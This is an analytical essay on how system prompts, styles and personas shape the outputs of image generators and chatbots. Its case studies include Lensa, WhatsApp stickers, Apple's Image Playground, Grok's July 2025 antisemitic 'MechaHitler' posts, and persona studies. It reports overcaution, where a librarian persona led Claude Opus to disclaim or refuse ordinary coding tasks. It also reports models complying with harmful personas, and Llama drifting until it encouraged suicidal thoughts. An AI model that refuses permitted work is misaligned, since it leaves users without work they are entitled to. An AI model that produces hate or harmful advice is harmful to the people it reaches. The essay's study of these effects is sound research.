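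Bias also increased as prompts became more complex. Naming one attribute tended to reduce the variety in others. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

The expanded prompts are harder to interpret. The language model that wrote them sometimes added a person's sex and age when the occupation implied neither. It described an agricultural scientist as a middle-aged man with a trimmed beard, and a home health aide as a woman in her late 40s. All the expansions that Park and colleagues print end with "Ultra HD, 4K, cinematic composition", and several call for realistic photography. They therefore differ from the bare occupations in both style and detail, and either could have affected who appeared in the pictures.

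#### Removing the system prompt

A more direct test is to run the same model without its system prompt. Removing it lowered the bias score, averaged over all the prompts, from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, though SANA1.5's score for gender rose from 0.906 to 0.916. On TIBET, another set of prompts, the averages fell by only 0.005 and 0.003. The default system prompts seem to add a little to the skew, but almost all of it remains without them.

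Park and colleagues found clearer effects in the text stage, before the model draws anything. They measured whether each occupation's embedding was closer to those of male words such as "man" and "he" or female words such as "woman" and "she". Deleting the system prompt weakened these gender associations. They also had the language model turn its internal representation back into words. The decoded text for neutral occupations often contained gendered terms when the system prompt was included, but much more rarely when it was removed.

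The decoded text and the pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. This fits the idea that assumptions enter through the system prompt and pass from the text into the picture, but 64% is not much above what chance could produce. If the text and the pictures each depicted men 70% of the time for unrelated reasons, they would still agree on gender 58% of the time. Park and colleagues also caution that the decoded text is a diagnostic tool and not necessarily what each image generator receives.

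#### FairPro and its costs

The proposed remedy, FairPro, replaces the fixed system prompt with a new one for each request. The language model already in the system identifies stereotypes that the user's prompt might bring out, then writes an instruction that keeps whatever the user specified and encourages variety in everything else. The image generator does not change.

The researchers compared FairPro with several alternatives on the bare occupations. In this table, "match" is an automatic score for how well the picture fits the prompt.

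| Setting | Qwen-Image bias | SANA1.5 bias | Qwen-Image match | SANA1.5 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.272 | 0.269 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.293 | 0.308 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 | 0.277 | 0.262 |

Across all four levels, FairPro lowered average bias to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and 0.790 for SANA1.5. It added about 1.6 seconds per request, increasing total time by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5. SANA1.5's pictures also matched the bare occupations slightly less well, though both models kept almost the same scores on GenEval, a general test of image quality. The benefit depended partly on how the researchers grouped ages. When they used young, middle-aged and older adults, Qwen-Image's bias score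 fell only from 0.728 to 0.727.

The fixed fairness instruction increased bias in both models. Developers should therefore measure the effect of a system prompt instruction rather than assume it works as intended.

FairPro changed the mix of people much more than deleting the default prompt did, so system prompts can clearly have a sizeable effect. But if an instruction calls for varied ethnicities and the pictures become more varied, the simplest explanation is that the model followed the instruction literally. FairPro also does not change the underlying model, which Park and colleagues list as a limitation.

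### Lensa's avatars

Lensa, a photo app made by Prisma Labs, became a worldwide hit in late 2022 because of a feature called Magic Avatars. According to The Wall Street Journal, users supplied photos and their gender, and the app returned artworks with labels such as "fairy princess", "cyborg", "anime" and "astronaut". Guinness explains in *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits* that the app trained a custom version of the image model Stable Diffusion on 10 to 20 of the user's headshots. The styles came from the app, not from descriptions users typed.

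Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review who has Asian heritage, tried the app and received 100 avatars. Sixteen were topless, and another 14 showed her in extremely skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Many looked like generic anime or video-game characters. A white female colleague got far fewer sexualised pictures, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got results much like Heikkilä's. When Heikkilä told the app to make male avatars, it produced some with clothes and neutral poses, including several in a white coat, but also some female nudes.

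Prisma Labs told Heikkilä that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders, in different ways. The company attributed it to the unfiltered web data used to train Stable Diffusion and said it had adjusted the relationship between certain words and images to reduce bias. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, said it had released the original model with a safety filter. Lensa apparently did not use that filter, which would have removed such pictures. The problem therefore depended on how the model was deployed as well as on the model itself.

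There is good evidence that the training data linked Asian women with sexual content. Heikkilä had reported that searching Stable Diffusion's data for "Asian" returned almost exclusively pornography. Stability AI later filtered out frequently repeated images, which weakens this kind of association.

The effect of the style presets is less clear. Heikkilä changed the gender setting but did not compare styles. In a 2022 newsletter for MIT Technology Review, she suggested that the male setting probably applied a different set of prompts, so the subject and the style may have changed together. If a hidden prompt for women mentioned fairies, the model would have been following it literally when it added wings, but not when it added nudity.

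If the app used the same presets for all the women, the presets alone cannot explain why those with Asian heritage got more sexualised pictures. The photos must have mattered too, perhaps because a style like anime produces different content for different faces. Heikkilä's counts combine all the styles, so they don't show whether this happened. One could check by running the same photos through "anime" and "astronaut" and counting the sexualised pictures for each.

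Prisma Labs later released a second version of the feature, which still used Stable Diffusion, according to The Decoder's *Lensa's AI selfie app is back with new "Magic Avatars 2.0"*. The company was still selling avatar packs in 2026, according to the App Store page for *Lensa AI*. It is not clear how often the current version sexualises its users.

### WhatsApp's stickers

In 2023 Meta was introducing a WhatsApp feature that turned a few words into a sticker, a small cartoon-like picture for messages. That November The Guardian found that the feature produced pictures of guns in response to "Palestinian", "Palestine" and "Muslim boy Palestinian", as Arab News' *WhatsApp's sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including 'Palestine'* (2023) reports.

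NDTV's *WhatsApp's AI Shows Palestinian Children With Guns And Israelis With Books* reports that one search for a Muslim boy in Palestine produced four pictures of children, one of whom held a rifle resembling an AK-47. "Palestine" produced a hand holding a gun. "Israel" produced a flag and a man dancing, and "Israeli boy" produced children smiling and playing football. Even "Israeli army" produced soldiers who were smiling and praying. According to Mezha's *WhatsApp AI creates an image of a boy with a gun* (2023), those soldiers carried no weapons.

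Meta said it was addressing the issue and had warned at launch that the models could return inaccurate results. Some Meta employees had already reported the problem internally. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks harm from AI systems, classed the case as an AI incident in *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts* (2023). Public reports do not establish whether the sticker generator still behaves this way.

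The Guardian's comparison varied the subject but kept the sticker style, so it shows an association between certain words and guns but not whether the style contributed. The same model might also have drawn a "Palestinian boy" with a gun in a photographic style, perhaps because news pictures and their captions often link Palestinians with armed conflict.

The soldiers without weapons suggest that the sticker style did not add guns to every subject, though it may have added them to some. A cartoon-like look could favour political cartoons, which contain more guns, or children's illustrations, which contain fewer. Comparing stickers with photographs of the same subjects would help show whether the style had an effect, but it would take many pictures, because The Guardian's reporters found that results varied between users.

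### Apple's Image Playground

Early versions of Image Playground, Apple's tool for making pictures on its phones, tablets and computers, offered only two styles, Animation and Illustration. According to iDownloadBlog's *Image Playground exhibits racial biases when generating AI images from prompts* (2025), the tool drew faces only in cartoon-like styles to minimise bias. Apple probably had other reasons too, since a cartoon is less likely to pass for a real photograph of someone. Axios' *Apple has a style problem* (2024) discussed the tool in light of Apple's long preference for closed, curated products.

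In February 2025 the machine-learning scientist Jochem Gietema published a test of the tool. He added a series of prompts to a photo of his own face to see whether they would affect the skin tone in the picture. In some results his skin became significantly darker and his hair changed considerably. The wording of a prompt could therefore still change someone's apparent race, even though the tool was limited to cartoons.

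This was a fairly good test of the prompts, because the face stayed the same. But it did not test the effect of the style, since the tool could not produce a photographic version for comparison. Gietema's results fit two explanations. A cartoon may make such changes more likely, because it simplifies a face and leaves the model more freedom over colour and hair, or the model may have linked certain words with skin tone whatever the style.

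Apple has since dropped most of the limits on style. AppleInsider's *iOS 26 brings new ChatGPT powered styles to Genmoji and Image Playground* reports that in 2025 Apple added styles powered by ChatGPT, including anime and an "Any Style" option that lets users describe the look they want. In June 2026 Apple announced a new version that can make photorealistic pictures (Apple, 2026). The announcement covers editing tools and a hidden watermark but does not mention bias.

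Apple's current help page, *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*, recommends realistic images only for people aged 18 or over. It also says that the tool follows the chosen photo if a description does not match the person in it. If the tool does this reliably, it should prevent much of what Gietema found.

With the new version, a tester could also make the missing comparison by using the same photo and prompts in the Illustration and photorealistic styles and checking whether skin tone changes more in one of them. Comparing Gietema's old cartoons with new photorealistic images would not work, because Apple has replaced the model as well as adding styles.

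### Comparisons between styles

Few researchers, if any, seem to have published a controlled comparison of styles. Such a test would give one model the same requests and the same starting noise, change only the style word ("cartoon", "anime" or "photograph"), and count how often weapons, nudity or particular groups of people appear in the images.

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of style words. It found that many models specially trained for animation or art scored as more biased than others. But it compares separately trained models, not different style words in one model. The bias scores also reflect the tendency of many of these models to draw particular characters or art styles whatever the prompt requested. An anime model that drew the same heroine when someone requested a bus would score as more biased, but this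 tells us little about how the word "anime" affects a general-purpose model.

Research on the prompts that people write is less direct. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, analysed more than six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share versions of Stable Diffusion. Over seven months, users relied more and more on popular tags and descriptors. Prompts with similar wording were also associated with less varied pictures. This is only a correlation, and people who copy each other's style words often copy the subject too. For example, one common pattern combines "masterpiece" and "best quality" with a girl, glossy lips and a seductive smile.

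If developers train new models on these pictures and their prompts, a term of praise like "masterpiece" may become linked with sexualised women.

### The style choices inside bias audits

Comparisons between styles are scarce partly because many researchers who audit image generators choose a photographic style before they start counting who appears in the pictures. They do this because it is easier to tell who appears in a realistic photograph.

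*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) examines what kinds of people image generators draw for words such as "poor", "powerful" or "friendly". The researchers requested a "portrait" of each kind of person and wanted colour photographs. DALL-E 2 mostly produced them, and the researchers repeated the request when it did not. Midjourney tended to produce artistic interpretations. A special setting made its pictures photorealistic but mostly black and white, and adding "color photograph" gave colours so stylised that they obscured the person's skin. Adding "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a popular colour film, finally worked. The researchers also used it for Stable Diffusion, whose pictures had been painterly and abstract.

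The film name is itself a style constraint and may have affected the results. People who mention a film in a caption are probably often keen photographers, whose choice of subjects may differ from other people's. With no trait in the prompt, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which had received the film name, tended to draw women, while DALL-E 2, which had not, tended to draw men. This difference may come from the models, but the film name could also explain part of it, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

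Some results are less open to this objection. All three systems associated "poor" with darker-skinned men, including the one whose prompt had no film name. Fraser and colleagues also compared opposite traits, such as "powerful" and "powerless", within each system. Any film name was the same for both traits, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them, although such differences might not appear in another style.

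The researchers needed photographs because less realistic pictures were harder to classify consistently. All three labelled every picture, and they agreed least about Stable Diffusion's, which looked the least realistic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about skin colour was 0.54 for Stable Diffusion and 0.64 for DALL-E 2. If a comparison with photographs found more variety among the people in cartoons, this might only be because observers found them harder to classify.

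In a later audit, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how image generators depict beauty and ugliness. They fixed the style even more firmly by beginning every prompt with "A full length realistic photo of", which they chose because it consistently gave the most realistic pictures. They made 5,984 pictures with two models and had 60 social media users rate 1,200 of them. The participants saw lighter skin in 86.5% of these pictures and explicit content in 22%, even though the developers of one model had trained it only on pictures considered safe for work.

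The opening phrase specifies a person's whole body. A phrase specifying a portrait might well have led to a lower share of explicit pictures, because portraits usually show only the head and shoulders. The 22% rate therefore applies to full-length realistic photographs, and an app that makes cartoon avatars with the same models could have a higher or lower rate.

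## Tone instructions and assigned personas in chatbots

A chatbot's tone usually comes from plain sentences in its system prompt, so a developer can delete one sentence, repeat the same requests and see what changes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in July 2025 after its Grok bot on the social network X praised Hitler. xAI concluded that three lines about tone and manner were responsible, but it published few details of its tests.

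### The Grok posts of July 2025

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Two days later the company changed Grok's published system prompt. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI now told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

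At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a separate software update added a set of outdated instructions, apparently by accident. The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces them along with the rest of xAI's later statement. The instructions described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for holding opinions without caring who objects. Grok was also meant to be sceptical of mainstream authority, mention any news related to the user's post, and reflect the post's tone in its replies.

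The next day, an X user posted a TikTok screenshot of a woman, and another user asked Grok who she was. Grok wrongly named her as Cindy Steinberg and wrote that she was celebrating the deaths of white children in recent Texas floods. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, explains that the phrase refers to an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. NPR found what seemed to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods.

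When users asked about the surname, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. One user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok chose Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game character. According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

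xAI removed the published "politically incorrect" line that day. At 3:13 p.m. it disabled the bot on X, about 16 hours after the outdated instructions had gone live. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as CBS News reported.

### xAI's tests of individual lines

xAI gave its explanation late on 11 July. It blamed the outdated instructions, and not the published line or the underlying model. The company had run "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see which of them matter. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it named three lines as the cause:

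- a description of Grok as telling it like it is and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- an instruction to reply "just like a human", keep it engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

xAI wrote that these lines had sometimes led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to engage the user. They had also led it to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the instruction about tone, which it said had made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

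The statement also says that xAI tests a new model before release, first by itself and then connected to the X bot, with the bot's system prompt and tools, against the range of personas found on X. This procedure is sensible, but the outdated instructions arrived through a change to other software, and xAI has not explained whether that change went through the same tests. After the incident, xAI replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. Outsiders have little information for judging these tests. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI released its next model, Grok 4, without the usual safety report, and that the company said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details.

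xAI did not publish the results of its ablations either. Outsiders do not know how many requests it tried, how it decided which replies were unacceptable, or how often such replies appeared with and without each line. One of the three lines might have been enough to cause the posts, or they might have done so only together. An instruction to match a post's tone, for example, should matter most when the post is hostile, while an instruction not to fear giving offence could affect replies to any post.

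It is also unclear whether the published "politically incorrect" line was in the prompt during these tests. The line was live when the posts began, so it may have contributed to them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI soon restored a similar line that called for empirical evidence, so the company evidently did not consider the original line the main cause.

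xAI also did not name "maximally based" among the causes. If tone had worked by calling up extreme parts of the internet, one might have expected that phrase to be among the strongest cues. Perhaps xAI found that it made little difference, or perhaps it never tested the phrase separately.

### Weighing the explanations

The reply about the surname is the hardest one for xAI to explain. A news report in the AI Incident Database traces the whole series of posts to the request to identify the woman. According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, the offensive comment in the screenshot was about women in the military, not Jews. Grok therefore could not have been echoing an antisemitic message in the request or the screenshot.

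Other parts of the reply have simpler explanations. The outdated instructions required Grok to mention related news, which may be why it brought up the floods. Grok also quoted Steinberg as calling the dead children "future fascists". Czopek reports that a troll account under that name had posted this claim, so Grok probably retrieved the account's posts.

Grok may have copied the remark about the surname from angry replies to the troll account, if it had retrieved those too. This would fit xAI's broader claim that the update made the bot susceptible to existing posts on X. Otherwise, the remark probably came from training data in which provocative political posts and the meme appear together. xAI's records of what Grok had retrieved could settle the question, but the company has not released them.

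Copying and compliance explain the Hitler answer better. The user's question invited an extreme reply, and it appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network known for extremist content. Neo-Nazi accounts also goaded Grok into further statements. But Engadget reports that Grok made some Nazi references without prompting and, in *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*, that it also brought up Steinberg unprompted in other posts. CBS News found that Grok sometimes admitted it had misidentified her, then made more antisemitic comments later in the same conversation. Musk's explanation that the bot was too compliant does not explain these cases.

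The tone instructions could plausibly have called up extremist associations. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's output did not surprise him, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. "Politically Incorrect" is also the name of a board on the forum 4chan. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, describes a campaign in which users planned to defeat anti-abuse software by replacing racial slurs with company names. On the day the campaign began, they used the word "google" at more than five times its normal rate. But the phrase "politically incorrect" is also common in newspaper columns and comedy, and nobody outside xAI knows how much text from the board Grok was trained on.

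Some experts suspected that the model itself had changed. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He was speaking before xAI published its explanation, and about the "politically incorrect" line, not the outdated instructions. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

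The failure seems to have been limited to the X bot, which counts against this. xAI said that no other service using a Grok model was affected, and Understanding AI reported that the chatbot on xAI's website had not changed in the same way. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that users could still talk to Grok privately after xAI had frozen its account on X. If these versions shared an underlying model, the cause must have been something added to the X bot.

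Training could still have made Grok more susceptible to the outdated instructions. According to another CBS News article, xAI had told people training Grok to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". A model trained to avoid such content might react more strongly to a line about offending people who are politically correct. One could test this by giving the same instructions to models from several companies.

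Based on the public evidence, the outdated instructions probably started the episode, and text from X made it worse. It is still uncertain whether the first antisemitic remark came from associations learned in training.

The name "MechaHitler" came back within days for a different reason. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, and some searches found the viral posts about MechaHitler. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its fix, an instruction not to rely on outside sources about Grok's identity. The software engineer Sean Goedecke worries that news reports about Grok's outbursts could also enter its training data and strengthen the link between the name "Grok" and the behaviour.

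### Political answers under successive system prompts

The New York Times ran its own test, which outsiders can assess more easily than xAI's. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API and the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

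With the 11 July prompt, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The reporters also tried a business version of Grok without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral.

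This is good evidence that system prompts can change the substance of a chatbot's answers, but weaker evidence for latent associations. xAI had asked for politically incorrect claims and distrust of the media, so a move to the right was partly compliance with the instructions. The answers that moved left are harder to explain that way, though some may have moved by chance. xAI also changed several lines between versions, so the comparison cannot show which line mattered.

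### Sarcastic and cold personas

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande and colleagues assigned ChatGPT 90 personas and found that its output became up to six times as toxic, depending on the persona. Developers have since changed their models and safety training, so those figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, studied personas over long conversations. They used DeepSeek-V3 to write 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, divided equally among entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They ran every script on three models, testing each model with no added persona, a sarcastic persona and a cold persona, which produced 90,000 replies. Because the user's messages were the same in every condition, the researchers could attribute consistent differences within a model to the persona prompt.

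DeepSeek-V3 also rated each reply on five scales from 1 to 7. Five people rated 36 sample replies, and the model received three of these as a guide each time. On separate test cases, its harm ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating, but its ratings of how human the reply seemed correlated at only 0.54.

The table gives the change from each model's default behaviour over the first 33 turns.

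| Persona and rating | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic: harm | +1.92 | +1.90 | +2.79 |
| Sarcastic: negative emotion | +2.99 | +3.10 | +4.05 |
| Sarcastic: inappropriate communication | +3.37 | +3.50 | +4.55 |
| Cold: empathic language | −2.89 | −2.61 | −3.23 |
| Cold: human-likeness | −2.52 | −2.60 | −2.71 |

These are large changes on a seven-point scale, though the rating method may have influenced them. The researchers did not give the judge the persona prompt, but they did give it three human-rated replies chosen to match the persona. Its scores for sarcastic replies, for example, could therefore have been pulled towards the human ratings of other sarcastic replies.

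The personas also weakened as conversations went on. For the sarcastic persona, the average distance from the default on the three relevant scales fell from 2.78 points early in the conversation to 1.16 late for DeepSeek-V3, and from 2.84 to 1.12 for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini-2.5-Flash barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.65. All three models also became somewhat warmer under the cold persona. The drift was faster in finance, medicine and mental health than in entertainment.

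A simple version of the mixture account does not easily explain this. Each sarcastic reply in the conversation should be further evidence of a sarcastic speaker, so the persona should grow stronger. Post-training may steadily pull the model towards its default persona and outweigh this evidence. The set-up may also have contributed, because the scripted user never reacted to mockery and kept asking earnest questions, which may prompt earnest answers. To keep long conversations manageable, the software also passed the models only part of the history, so early sarcastic replies may have been missing from the input.

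Reani and colleagues also wrote a deliberately unethical and psychologically harmful persona and tested it on one high-risk mental-health message, 100 times per model. Every time, DeepSeek's service blocked the request or returned an error, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona, and Gemini-2.5-Flash complied. DeepSeek's blocks came from its infrastructure, so they may not show how the underlying model would have behaved.

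### Whether a harmful score means an unintended association

The sarcastic persona's replies scored as more harmful, but they don't clearly show that a style can bring unwanted content with it, because the prompt asked for more than sarcasm. It told the model to be impatient and "mildly mocking", to imply that the user's question was naive and to joke about serious matters. It also told the model, in cruder words, to try to annoy the user, and it included three sample dialogues.

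A model that mocks a worried patient is following those instructions. The higher ratings for negative emotion and inappropriate communication are therefore mostly evidence that the models complied, though they may also have copied from the samples. The harm rating is less clear. It rose less than the other two in every model, and a person could reasonably consider mockery harmful in itself, especially when the user is in distress. The harm score most likely rose because the models did what the prompt asked.

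The researchers' prompt required the advice to remain sound and helpful, which makes a better test possible. If the sarcastic persona recommended riskier investments or dismissed serious symptoms, it would be producing content the prompt had ruled out. Reani and colleagues did not rate the quality of the advice separately, so their data cannot show whether this happened.

To check whether a sarcastic tone makes a chatbot's advice worse, a tester could rewrite its sarcastic and default replies in the same neutral tone and have doctors or financial advisers compare them without knowing which was which. Worse advice would not prove that the model was drawing on text by dismissive people, since it might simply make more mistakes when its replies must be funny as well as correct. The kinds of mistakes would help separate these explanations. If the model was drawing on dismissive text, its replies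 should too often tell users that nothing is wrong, whereas if the task was just harder, the errors should include needless alarm as well.

The distinction affects how a developer can fix the problem. If the model is obeying a harsh instruction, asking for dry humour without the mockery should remove most of the harm. But if sarcasm itself is linked to bad advice, a gentler instruction may still produce some bad advice.

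Grok's instructions fall between these cases. They gave the bot permission to offend, but nothing in them called for comments on a stranger's surname.

### A librarian asked to write code

Compliance with instructions is easier to rule out as an explanation when a persona comes with no instructions about behaviour. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others were short biographies of Maya, an engineer who likes structure, Ron, an engineer who likes minimal code, and Linnea, a research librarian. They ran each combination five times, for 480 answers in total.

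Linnea was the control persona, included to test whether any long biography would change the results. Her biography did not mention code, hedging or declining requests. Yet 55 of Claude Opus's 60 answers as Linnea contained an in-character disclaimer, such as that she was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve answers contained no code, and the average share of tests that the code passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. GPT-5.5 produced no such disclaimers in its 59 complete answers, and its score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

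The refusals account for most of the fall. An answer without code scored zero, so the other 48 answers must have averaged about 0.84. If they had matched the neutral prompt's 0.92, the overall score would still have fallen to 0.74.

Salomon and colleagues decided to count the disclaimers only after noticing them, so the finding needs a fresh test. The difference between the models in how far correctness fell was also no longer statistically significant once they allowed for having only twelve tasks (p = 0.116), so the exact effect on correctness is uncertain. But disclaimers appeared in most of Claude Opus's answers to every task and in none of GPT-5.5's, so the two models clearly responded to this biography differently.

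Ron's persona included a more direct cue. His biography mentioned that his code was usually shorter than his colleagues'. Claude Opus wrote answers 30% shorter as Ron than with the neutral prompt, and GPT-5.5's were 25% shorter. Both models followed this stated habit, but only Claude Opus acted on an unstated limit to Linnea's skills.

Linnea is a closer example of a latent association than the sarcastic persona, because nothing in her biography asked for a refusal. Still, a reader might expect a librarian asked for TypeScript to say "I'm not a programmer". Claude Opus may have inferred this from the role's meaning rather than from a pattern in stories about librarians. It may also have had more training in staying in character. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measured only the models' answers.

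Whatever the cause, developers should test a persona on each model they use it with. If a company switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus and kept the same friendly persona, its coding assistant could start refusing tasks.

### Personas inside the model

Researchers can also examine what a persona prompt does inside a model. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across these numbers, and some directions correspond to recognisable traits.

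A *persona vector* is a direction for one character trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues computed such vectors by prompting a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to avoid it. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers call this steering. Steering is useful evidence because it changes the model's behaviour directly, whereas a correlation between activations and a trait might have some other cause.

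Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to map whole characters. They chose 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and used a language model to help write five system prompts for each. They asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. After discarding answers that did not express the role, they averaged the activations separately for answers that played it fully and those that played it partly, so one role could yield two vectors. They obtained between 377 and 463 vectors for each of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

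The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards the other. The models' default persona was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly, as the average for the default persona minus the average across the $R$ roles that the model played fully:

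$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_{r}$$

Steering towards the Assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. Steering slightly away from it made the models more likely to take on a role completely. For example, a model playing a lawyer would usually still describe itself as a language model, but this steering made it more likely to lose that identity. Steering further away often produced a mystical, theatrical way of speaking, whatever the assigned role.

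This might help explain why Claude Opus spoke as Linnea, the librarian, while GPT-5.5 behaved like an assistant that had read her biography. The prompt may have moved Claude Opus further from its default persona than it moved GPT-5.5. Checking this would require access to both models' activations, which their developers do not make public.

The axis is also relevant to tone instructions. Lu and colleagues computed vectors for 240 traits and compared them with the default persona. In Llama, the traits least like the default included "edgy", "irreverent", "sarcastic" and "flippant". Developers who ask for an edgy assistant may therefore be moving the model away from the character that post-training created, and possibly from some of its safe behavior. But traits far from the default aren't necessarily harmful. Gemma's least similar traits included "poetic" and "romantic", and few people would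 expect a romantic chatbot to produce extremist content.

A model can also leave its default persona without a persona prompt. Conversations about coding and other bounded tasks kept models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such failures by keeping activations within a normal range along the axis, without making the models less capable.

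These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Reani and colleagues, because the two studies started with different personas. Lu and colleagues started with the default persona, while Reani and colleagues assigned one and found that models drifted back towards their defaults, faster on sensitive topics than on entertainment. Both studies found that a persona can weaken over a conversation, so testing only the first reply could miss a problem or exaggerate it.

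To find the source of these characters, Lu and colleagues also ran the post-trained Gemma model's answers through its base model and found almost identical main directions. This suggests that the model had learned to distinguish such characters in pretraining. But the base model was only reading text that the post-trained model had written, so although it represents the characters in a similar way, it might not produce them when given the same prompts.

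The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers a way to interpret these findings. It treats the Assistant as one of many characters that a language model learned in pretraining. On this view, the language model does what its character would do in the given context. This resembles the mixture formula, except that the language model infers a kind of character instead of a kind of source.

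The persona selection model predicts that a tone instruction will bring in traits in groups. A developer who asks for an edgy character may also get other traits that edgy people tended to have in the training text. The prediction fits Linnea's refusals and, more loosely, Grok's remark about the surname. It fits less well with GPT-5.5, which wrote the code even after reading Linnea's biography. This could be explained by supposing that GPT-5.5 remained the Assistant throughout, but then the account can explain either outcome after the fact and still needs a way to predict which one will occur.

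A tester with access to an open model could use persona vectors to check whether a tone instruction also brings out an unwanted trait. The tester could add "be edgy" to the system prompt, ask a set of harmless questions and measure whether the activations move along the vector for malice. If they do, the tester can remove that movement and check whether hostile replies become rarer while the edgy tone remains. If the hostility and the edgy tone both disappear, the model may not separate edginess from malice, and the developer would do better to choose another tone.

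## Output formats and question formats as cues

Asking for a Python string, or writing a question in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), can change the content of a model's answer as well as its layout. The reason is less obvious than with an edgy tone, because a format has no personality. The model often learns the link between format and content in post-training, from data that the developer chose.

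### How a format becomes a cue

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each intended to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, solving maths problems or declining harmful requests. The datasets usually come from different sources, so each has its own vocabulary, layout and way of asking questions. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that a model learns these features along with the behaviour. It may then produce the behaviour whenever a prompt has similar features.

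A model can learn to tie a behavior to an incidental feature of a dataset because datasets seldom include examples of when not to use the behavior. Suppose every request in a coding dataset is in formal English. The model can predict the answers equally well by learning to write code when someone asks for it, or by learning to write code when the English is formal. Only examples from outside the dataset, such as formal requests for a poem, would count against the second rule, and the developer may not have included enough of them in training.

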